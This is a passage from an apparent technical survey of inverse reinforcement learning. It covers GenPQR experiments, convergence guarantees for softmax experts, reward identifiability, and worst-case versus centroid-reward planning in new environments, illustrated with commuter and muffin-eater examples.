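The experiments compare GenPQR with DeepPQR (Geng et al., 2020), which also uses an anchor action but estimates that action's value only from transitions in which the expert took it. The test environment has five continuous state variables and five actions. In the comparison below, both methods used the same estimated policy, and errors are mean squared errors averaged over 100 runs.

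| Trajectories | Share of anchor actions | DeepPQR error | GenPQR error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR's advantage is largest when anchor actions are scarce. With 40 actions and 2,500 trajectories, only about 800 transitions involve the anchor action. DeepPQR's error then exceeds 4, while GenPQR's stays below 0.5 because GenPQR uses transitions from all actions.

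GenPQR's error also depended on the methods used to estimate the policy and fit the regression. In a test with 1,000 trajectories, the error was 0.37 when the policy came from an ordinary neural-network classifier and 0.63 when it came from adversarial IRL, a more elaborate method. Replacing the neural-network regression with boosted decision trees raised the error to 1.07 for both policies, worse than DeepPQR's 0.79. Using the logarithm of the estimated policy directly as the reward gave an error of 3.40.

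Another experiment took the normalisation from a second dataset, which recorded states and noisy rewards but not actions. This dataset gives an estimate of the average reward in each state under the expert's policy, which can serve as g if μ is set to π. With 20 actions and 5,000 extra trajectories, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with an anchor. The extra data help because they include measurements of the reward itself.

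In all these tests, the simulated expert followed the softmax rule exactly and the true reward satisfied the normalisation. The results therefore show how well GenPQR estimates a reward when its assumptions hold, but not how well it does so when the expert model or the anchor is wrong.

### Three guarantees for general state spaces

Three other papers prove results for softmax experts in continuous or otherwise very large state spaces: one by Belomestny and colleagues, one by van der Laan and colleagues, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026). They differ in what they assume and what they try to learn.

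| Work | Main assumptions | What it estimates | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | Known transitions; candidate rewards linear in d features | The candidate that best predicts the expert | Squared error falls as 1/n for n trajectories |
| Belomestny and colleagues | Smooth Q-function; known temperature; expert soon forgets its starting state | The fitting reward closest to zero | Squared error falls at a rate that depends on smoothness and dimension |
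| van der Laan and colleagues | Every action has at least some minimum probability; good estimates of the policy and the transitions | One number at a time, such as the value of a policy | Confidence intervals that are valid in large samples |

The method that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analyse chooses the reward with the lowest estimated (non)compatibility score in the entropy-regularised model. They show that the score equals λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the expert's trajectories and those of the softmax policy for that reward. The KL divergence measures how badly one distribution predicts samples from another. For example, the muffin eater's score under a constant reward is log 3 because the softmax policy gives probability one third to a choice the muffin eater always makes. With enough data, the method therefore chooses the reward that best predicts the expert's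 actions.

If transitions are deterministic and some candidate reward fits the expert, the KL divergence averages about d/(2n) for large n. With 50 features (d) and 2,500 demonstrations (n), that is about 0.01. Earlier bounds for this kind of IRL shrank only as 1/√n. The researchers also prove that no method can learn the d reward weights at a faster rate.

Random transitions complicate this result. If the commuter meets clear traffic on 81 mornings instead of 80, the demonstrations have a slightly higher return under any reward that favours clear traffic, even though the commuter did nothing to cause this. Maximising the likelihood of only the actions avoids this effect of luck, but the resulting optimisation problem over rewards is generally not convex and may be hard to solve. It is an open question whether any method can be both statistically optimal and computationally tractable here.

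The features replace the normalisation. The weights are unique if no nonzero combination of features has the form v(s) − γE[v(s')], except on behaviour that never occurs. The user's choice of features can meet this condition even if the chosen class doesn't contain the expert's reward.

Belomestny and colleagues use no reward features. They estimate the policy by maximum likelihood from one long recording of N steps, then choose the v that minimizes the mean squared reward, weighted by the expert's visits. For the commuter, this gives about 0.02 for the main road, −0.17 for the side road, 0.01 for clear traffic and −0.03 for a jam. With these rewards, almost all of the main road's lead comes from the roads themselves, and the commuter would still prefer the main road after the widening. Choosing a small reward is mathematically convenient, but nothing suggests that people's rewards are small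 in this sense.

In m dimensions, with a Q-function of smoothness β, the squared error is of order N^(−2β/(m+2β)), up to logarithmic factors. For the helicopter's twelve coordinates and β = 2, halving the unsquared error takes 256 times as much data. A lower bound shows that no method can improve on this rate, even when v is fixed in advance. The softmax assumption removes the need to visit every state, but without good features, learning can still be very slow in high dimensions.

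The rate above applies if the learner can compute the exact projection that selects v, which requires knowing the transitions. Belomestny and colleagues also give an algorithm that approximates unknown transitions with a finite set of basis functions. Its error bound multiplies the policy error by 1/(1 − γ)⁴, or 10⁸ for γ = 0.99, and by further constants that depend on the basis.

Van der Laan and colleagues ask how precisely the data determine a particular quantity, such as the difference in value between two policies, rather than trying to bound the error of the whole reward. Plugging an estimated policy and estimated values into the formula for such a quantity usually gives a biased estimate, because flexible machine-learning models smooth over details. They derive a correction that removes the leading part of this bias. In simulations with 10,000 trajectories, the correction reduced the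 bias in the estimate of one policy's value from 0.082 to 0.014, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value in 97 per cent of runs. With 2,500 trajectories, the intervals for a harder quantity contained the true value in only 90 per cent of runs.

They also applied the method to 731 episodes of illness from a 1987 American survey, in which employed people decided each day whether to work and whether to see a doctor. The anchor was going to work without seeing a doctor. The estimated reward for staying at home without seeing a doctor at the onset of illness rose from 0.18 to 0.86 when the assumed discount factor was raised from 0.90 to 0.99. The estimated effect of barring doctor's visits during the first three days varied much less, staying between 0.38 and 0.41 for all three discount factors tried. This effect is a difference between two policies in the same environment,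 so it doesn't depend on v.

### When the expert is not softmax

For any policy that gives every action a positive probability, the reward formula finds rewards that make it a perfect softmax policy. So unless the learner restricts the rewards, data on actions alone can't refute the assumption that the agent follows a softmax policy. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out, the method still returns a well-defined reward when this assumption is false, but that reward may not be the agent's own.

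If a driver takes the wrong one of two actions 5 per cent of the time because of lapses in attention, whatever is at stake, a softmax observer infers that the right action's value is always higher by λ log 19, or about 2.9λ. Braking for a child then looks as important as picking the faster lane. (Non)compatibility avoids this mistake because it uses only the total loss from the lapses and makes no assumption about how their frequency depends on the stakes, but it leaves many more candidate rewards.

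Restricting the class of rewards lets the learner detect some errors. If no candidate fits, the method of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour converges to the one that best predicts the expert's actions, and some KL divergence remains no matter how many demonstrations there are. The learner can check for this by testing whether a more flexible classifier predicts new actions much better. If it doesn't, the softmax model may still be wrong, because a reward in the class may happen to imitate the driver's lapses.

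A wrong temperature leaves the ranking of policies in the original environment unchanged, but it can distort the inferred reward when the normalisation is in fixed units. Choices determine only the ratio r/λ, so doubling the assumed λ doubles the inferred leads but not the values fixed by the normalisation. Suppose the user correctly sets the main road to 0, clear traffic to 1 and a jam to 0, but assumes λ = 0.2 instead of 0.1. The inferred lead doubles to 0.4, which makes the side road worth −0.1 instead of 0.1, so the commuter seems to dislike the view they actually enjoyed.

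Even when the choice probabilities are exactly softmax, they can be interpreted in more than one way. If the council closes the side road, the commuter's average reward rises by about 0.024, because the commuter no longer loses 0.2 on 12 per cent of mornings. If the commuter was taking the side road by mistake, the closure helps. But if the commuter had unseen reasons for taking it, such as an errand, the entropy term stands for the value of acting on those reasons, and the closure lowers the sum of the average reward and the entropy term by about 0.013.

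The same ambiguity affects the survey of sick employees. Barring early doctor's visits has an estimated benefit for patients, but the estimate leaves out the shocks. If the shocks stand for symptoms that the survey didn't record, the model implies that the restriction makes patients worse off, because an agent who chooses optimally can't gain from having fewer options.

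## Choosing a reward to plan with

An engineer who has found a reward that fits the demonstrations usually wants to compute a policy from it and deploy that policy. Lazzati and colleagues (2025) call a reward usable if the resulting policy does acceptably well under the expert's true reward. None of the three plausible conditions they examine guarantees that a reward is usable.

### Three conditions that fall short

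In the muffin eater example, the true reward is 1 for the muffin, 0.99 for the cake and −1 for the soup. Each of the first three rewards below meets one of the conditions. The planner may output any policy whose return is within 0.01 of the best.

| Condition met | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Worst choice the planner may make | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the feasible set | 1 | 0 | 1 | Soup | 2 |
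| Expert's policy is the only optimal one | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | Soup | 2 |
| Score of at most 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 1 | Soup | 2 |
| All near-optimal policies resemble the expert's | 1 | 0 | 0 | Muffin 99% of the time, otherwise soup | 0.02 |

The first reward is feasible, but it ties the expert's policy with another, and a planner may return the other one. In the extreme case, the all-zero reward ties every policy. Requiring the expert's policy to be the only optimal one removes the tie, which would be enough for a perfect planner. But real planners stop at an approximately optimal policy, which can still be a bad one. The third condition, a low (non)compatibility score, is weaker than feasibility, so it doesn't guarantee a good policy either.

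The last row meets a sufficient condition for planning with the learned reward, which is that every policy within ε of the best return under that reward visits states and takes actions about as often as the expert does. Policies with similar occupancy measures have similar returns under every reward, so whichever of these policies the planner outputs, its loss under the true reward r^E is small.

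For a deterministic expert whose policy we know, such a reward always exists. It gives 1 for the expert's action in each state the expert visits, and 0 for everything else. An episode in which the planner's policy departs from the expert's earns at least 1 less than the best return, so a policy within ε of the best return departs in at most a fraction ε of episodes. Its true loss is then at most 2Hε. (The paper doesn't give this construction.) But the reward works only because maximizing it means copying the expert, which we could do directly since we already know the expert's policy.

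The condition may be impossible to meet if the expert randomises. Suppose a commuter tosses a coin to choose between the two roads. Any reward that makes the coin toss optimal also makes it optimal to always take either road, but a policy that always takes one road doesn't resemble the commuter's.

### No single reward is close to the true one

One could ask for more: a reward r that gives every policy, good or bad, nearly the return it has under the true reward. Lazzati and colleagues measure this by

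d^all(r, r^E) = max over π of |J^π(r) − J^π(r^E)|.

A reward with a small d^all would be usable, but no algorithm can always find one, even if it knows the environment and the expert's policy exactly. For example, the constant rewards 1 and −1 both fit any expert, and their returns are H and −H, so whatever reward the algorithm outputs is wrong by at least H for one of them.

That proof is a little unfair, since adding a constant to a reward doesn't change planning. But the commuter example shows that the problem is real. With rewards between −1 and 1, the main road's lead over the side road could be anything from 0 to 2.6. An observer who guesses 1.3 could be wrong by as much as 1.3, and watching the commuter for more mornings won't improve the guess.

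This appears to contradict earlier positive results. Metelli and colleagues, among others, had proved that they could estimate the feasible set with small errors in every reward, and such guarantees convert into guarantees on d^all. Lazzati and colleagues call the contradiction apparent and resolve it using the recipe that builds a feasible reward from values V and penalties A. For each choice of V and A, the earlier algorithms can produce a reward close to the one that this choice gives in the true environment, but they can't identify which choice is the expert's.

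Suppose a learner is told that the commuter's values are 1 for clear traffic, 0 for a jam and 0.8 for the fork, and that the side road has a penalty of 0.2. If the learner estimates the chance of clear traffic as 0.79 on the main road and 0.52 on the side road, it computes rewards of 0.8 − 0.79 = 0.01 for the main road and 0.8 − 0.52 − 0.2 = 0.08 for the side road. The true rewards are 0 and 0.1, so the errors are only 0.01 and 0.02. Without being told the values and the penalty, the learner can estimate every feasible reward equally well, but it doesn't know which one to use.

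### Three ways to plan in a new environment

If the environment stays the same, copying the expert is safe, and ambiguity about the reward does little harm. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies this ambiguity relative to the reward's intended use. The ambiguity is harmless for a given task if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same answer. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one is enough for planning.

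A new environment with transitions p′ usually breaks this condition, as the widened side road did for the commuter. There are three ways to proceed. The most common is to take any reward that fits and hope it is the right one. Maximum-entropy methods do this, and which reward they return depends on the optimiser. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* more deliberately chooses the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a baseline, but the argument for this choice concerns the old environment. The second way is to choose the policy that loses least under the worst reward that fits, and the third is to choose the policy that loses least on average over the rewards that fit.

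Here are the results of planning with each once the side road leads to clear traffic with probability 0.95. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the average treats all rewards that fit the demonstrations as equally likely. The commuter actually wants clear traffic and enjoys the view.

| Approach | Mornings on the main road | Largest possible loss | Loss for the true commuter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any fit: "wants clear traffic, enjoys the view" | 0% | 2.3 | 0 |
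| Any fit: "likes the main road for itself" | 100% | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| Worst case | 72% | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| Average | 100% | 0.9 | 0.25 |

The first row happens to use the true reward, so it loses nothing. But someone who picks a reward blindly cannot know whether it is the true one, and if it isn't, they risk the largest loss in the table.

### Guarding against the worst reward

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose the worst-case approach as a general principle for using learned rewards. Applied to planning, it chooses the policy π′ that minimises

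max over r in R of ( J*(r; p′) − J^{π′}(r; p′) ),

where R is the feasible set, restricted to rewards within some bounds, and J(r; p′) is a return in the new environment. Without bounds, the loss would be infinite.

After the widening, the main road's advantage over the side road for the commuter lies between −0.9 and 2.3. Always taking the main road could therefore lose up to 0.9, and always taking the side road could lose up to 2.3. Taking the main road with probability 2.3/3.2, or about 72 per cent, reduces the worst-case loss to about 0.65, the smallest any policy can achieve.

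The answer depends on the bounds. If the rewards for the roads were limited to between −0.1 and 0.1, while those for traffic still ran from −1 to 1, the lead would lie between −0.5 and 0.3. By the same calculation, the commuter would take the main road on only 37.5 per cent of mornings. The behaviour provides no evidence for either set of bounds.

An advantage of the approach is that it tolerates small disagreements among the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli give an example with three actions and two candidate rewards:

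| Candidate | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r_1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| r_2 | 1 − Δ | 1 | 0 |

The two candidates have different best actions, so the problem counts as ambiguous under the all-or-nothing test of Skalse and colleagues. Yet a1 loses at most Δ whichever candidate is true. The mixture of a1 and a2 with the smallest worst-case loss plays a1 with probability 1/(1 + Δ) and loses at most Δ/(1 + Δ). Lazzati and Metelli say that an equal mixture would be better than a1 alone, but this is a mistake, because the equal mixture loses 0.5 under r_1.

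They also found, to their surprise, that the best reward for planning may be one that doesn't fit the demonstrations. Suppose the candidate rewards for actions a1, a2 and a3 are (1, 0, 0.5), (0, 1, 0.5) and all mixtures of the two. The safe choice is a3, which earns at most 0.5 less than the best action under any candidate. No candidate makes a3 the only best action, so an engineer who wants to ensure that the planner picks it has to supply a reward from outside the set.

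#### Why the worst case is hard to compute

For a fixed policy π′, the loss J*(r; p′) − J^{π′}(r; p′) is convex in r, as is the (non)compatibility score. A convex function is easy to minimise because every local minimum is a global minimum. Here we have to maximise the loss, and a local search may stop at a corner of the set where the loss is far below its maximum. Checking every corner can be impractical, because the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of states.

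For any one rival policy, finding the reward that most favours it over π′ is an easy convex problem, but there can be too many rivals to check one by one. The commuter has only two roads, so there were only two rivals, whereas an environment with 100 states and five actions has 5^100 deterministic policies, about 10^70.

Imitation in the original environment avoids this difficulty because the expert's policy is optimal there under every compatible reward, so it is the only policy the imitator needs to be compared with. Lazzati and Metelli point out that several classic imitation algorithms solve a worst-case problem of this simpler kind.

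#### What the worst-case algorithm does

Their own algorithm, Rob-ReL, compares two given policies instead of planning. It estimates how much better one is than the other under the unknown reward. This difference is linear in the reward, so its smallest value m and largest value M over the feasible set are easy to compute. Rob-ReL returns the midpoint (M + m)/2, which is wrong by at most (M − m)/2. For the commuter's two roads after the widening, it would return a difference of 0.7, with an error of at most 1.6.

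Lazzati and Metelli tested Rob-ReL on a road with three lanes and three kinds of object, where an imaginary person called Alice attaches a value to each kind. The algorithm accepts demonstrations and also statements that one policy or trajectory is at least as good as another. The test used one set of demonstrations and five comparisons. The true difference between the two policies was 0.39. Rob-ReL found a range from −0.62 to 1.02 and reported the midpoint, 0.2, with an error of at most 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward from the set could have produced an error of 1.64. The range includes zero, so the six pieces of feedback did not determine which policy Alice prefers.

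The method doesn't extend past tabular problems as it stands. It assumes finitely many states, and for each environment with demonstrations it needs an order of

(SAH⁵/(ε²ξ²)) × (S + log(1/δ))

exploration episodes. Here ξ is the amount of slack with which some reward satisfies all the feedback. This requirement excludes an expert declared to be exactly optimal, since no reward can make the expert better than optimal with room to spare.

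A version for linear MDPs looks possible, though the paper doesn't attempt one. The difference in value between two policies depends only on their average features, and the learner can already estimate the expert's shortfall under any linear reward. The optimisation would then have H × d unknowns, regardless of the number of states. It would still only compare two given policies, and planning against the worst reward would remain hard.

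### Averaging over the rewards that fit

The average loss is much easier to minimise. Let w(r) be the weight of each reward r that fits the demonstrations. The average loss of a policy π′ is the average of J*(r; p′), which doesn't depend on π′, minus the average of J^{π′}(r; p′). A policy's return is linear in the reward, so the second average equals the return of π′ under the mean reward. Minimising the average loss is therefore the same as planning with a single reward, the mean (or centroid) of the set. This still holds if the new environment adds constraints, such as a fuel limit.

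For the commuter, the mean of the rewards that fit is about 0.32 for the main road, −0.32 for the side road, 0.09 for clear traffic and −0.09 for a jam. After the widening, the main road still scores 0.61 higher than the side road under this mean, so planning with the mean chooses the main road every morning.

#### Which rewards to count

The mean depends on the weights. Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007 that all rewards between −1 and 1 should count equally, as in the commuter's case. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, object that this apparently neutral choice favours some policies over others. For example, a traveller might choose between a village with one café and a town with ten. If the roads carry no reward and the cafés' rewards are random, the best café is in the town ten times out of eleven.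 Before seeing any behaviour, an observer who uses these weights therefore expects the traveller to go to the town.

Their alternative bounds the values and penalties in the formula for feasible rewards, whereas the older approach bounds the rewards themselves. Under the new weights, every deterministic policy is equally likely in the demonstration environment, so the village and the town are equally likely too. If the bounds are large enough, the new set contains every reward between −1 and 1, along with some outside that range.

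This isn't obviously an improvement. A town with more cafés probably does attract more travellers, and the older weights reflect that. The new weights also depend on where the observer watched the expert, and the policies may no longer be equally likely in the new environment. Lazzati and Metelli accept the dependence on where the expert was watched because they don't claim that experts' rewards follow this distribution. They use it as a mathematical tool for finding a compromise between optimism and caution.

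#### The formulas

The new weights certainly give a simple answer. Earlier average-case methods approximate the mean reward by drawing many random rewards, but Lazzati and Metelli derive it exactly for three models of the expert. They give each mean in its simplest form, up to scale and an added constant.

| Expert | Mean reward for action a in state s |
|---|---|
| Optimal and deterministic | 1 for the expert's action, 0 for any other |
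| Softmax, entropy-regularised | log π^E(a\|s) |
| Softmax over ordinary optimal values | log( π^E(a\|s) / max_{a'} π^E(a'\|s) ) |

The first formula applies to the states the expert visits. In other states, the algorithm gives each of the A actions a reward of 1/A, since each is equally likely to be the best.

The formulas hold because every reward that fits is a sum of terms in the values V and a penalty for each action, and the new weights make V and −V equally likely. The value terms therefore average to zero, taking the transition probabilities with them, and only the average penalty remains. For an optimal expert, this penalty is zero for the action taken and a fixed amount for the others, so the mean reward can be rescaled to 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the rest. For an entropy-regularised softmax expert, the policy already determines the penalties, so the mean is the reward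 we get by setting v = 0.

This also means that, for a softmax expert, any weights under which V and −V are equally likely give the same mean reward.

### Replaying the expert's actions

When the values drop out, everything the expert might want from the future drops out too. For example, a commuter's possible love of clear traffic cancels a possible love of jams, leaving only an apparent liking for the main road. If the only decision is at the fork, the formula for an optimal expert sends the commuter down the main road however much the council improves the side road.

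Lazzati and Metelli describe this behaviour as an attempt to "replay" the expert's actions. They ran simulations on a 10 by 10 grid with five actions, one for each direction and one for staying put. In the new environment the directions are reversed, so the action "left" moves the agent right, and in some runs certain cells are forbidden. The optimal expert moves right for a few steps and then stops. They compared their policy with one that matches the expert's original visits to state-action pairs as closely as possible in the new environment. The two policies were quite similar, and the results for softmax experts were much the same. The main difference is that the matching policy gives more weight to states the expert visits often, whereas the mean reward weights all visited states equally.

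The simulation results don't include the policy's return under a true reward, so they show what the method does but not whether it serves the expert's goal.

A small calculation (not in the paper) shows what can go wrong. An expert presses "right" in four cells in a row and stays in the fifth. The mean reward is 1 for pressing "right" in each of the first four cells and 1 for staying in the fifth. The planner then starts in the first cell with the arrows reversed. With a discount factor of 0.95, it walks to the fifth cell and stays there, as someone with that destination in mind would want. With a discount factor of 0.7, the fifth cell is too far away to be worth the walk, so the planner alternates forever between pressing "right", which moves it left, and stepping back.

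Lazzati and Metelli prove that, in the original environment, an optimal policy under the mean reward is also optimal under the expert's true reward, provided that the model of the expert is correct. They have no such guarantee for new environments. Fu, Luo and Levine had considered the log-policy reward in 2017 and found that it could lead to errors in new environments, so they added assumptions to obtain a reward that transfers better. The centroid result justifies the log-policy reward as the best choice on average for someone who has no further information. An observer who knows that commuters dislike jams would ignore that information by averaging over commuters who love them.

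### What scales and what does not

The formulas need no transition model of the original environment and no exploration there. A learner can compute the mean reward from demonstrations alone, by recording which actions the expert takes or estimating how often the expert takes each one. Planning still requires a model of the new environment or access to it.

The sample bounds depend on p_min, the smallest probability with which an episode of demonstrations reaches any given state that the expert visits. With S_E such states, a deterministic expert and episodes of at least S steps, the learner recovers the exact mean reward with probability at least 1 − δ from

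N ≥ log(S_E/δ) / p_min

demonstrations. With 1,000 visited states, p_min = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this is about 9,900. For an entropy-regularised softmax expert, an error of at most ε in every reward takes

N ≥ 16 log²(4SA/δ) / (ε² π_min p_min),

where π_min is a known lower limit on the probability of any action. With five actions, π_min = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, that comes to about 27 billion. An error of ε in the reward can then change the best achievable discounted return by up to ε/(1 − γ), and this bound concerns returns under the mean reward, not under the expert's.

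The dependence on the least-visited state is useful when rare events matter. If a driver brakes for a child once in 10,000 trips, braking gets full credit as soon as the event appears in the data, even though it barely affects the (non)compatibility score. But the learner must wait for every such event to appear. In a continuous space, p_min is typically zero, and the demonstrations never visited almost every state the planner meets. The formula then gives all actions in those states the same reward, so it can't guide the choice between them.

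Lazzati and Metelli therefore limit their method to tabular problems and leave large state spaces to future work. For softmax experts in a linear MDP, a classifier could predict action probabilities in unseen states from d numbers per stage. The logarithm of its prediction would be a reward for every state. However, the theorem behind this formula compares volumes of sets of rewards, which don't exist when there are infinitely many states. The justification would have to rest on the symmetry between V and −V instead. For deterministic experts, some imitation methods already reward a policy for staying close to the recorded states and actions in continuous spaces. These methods rely on the assumption, usually unstated, that the expert acts similarly in similar states.
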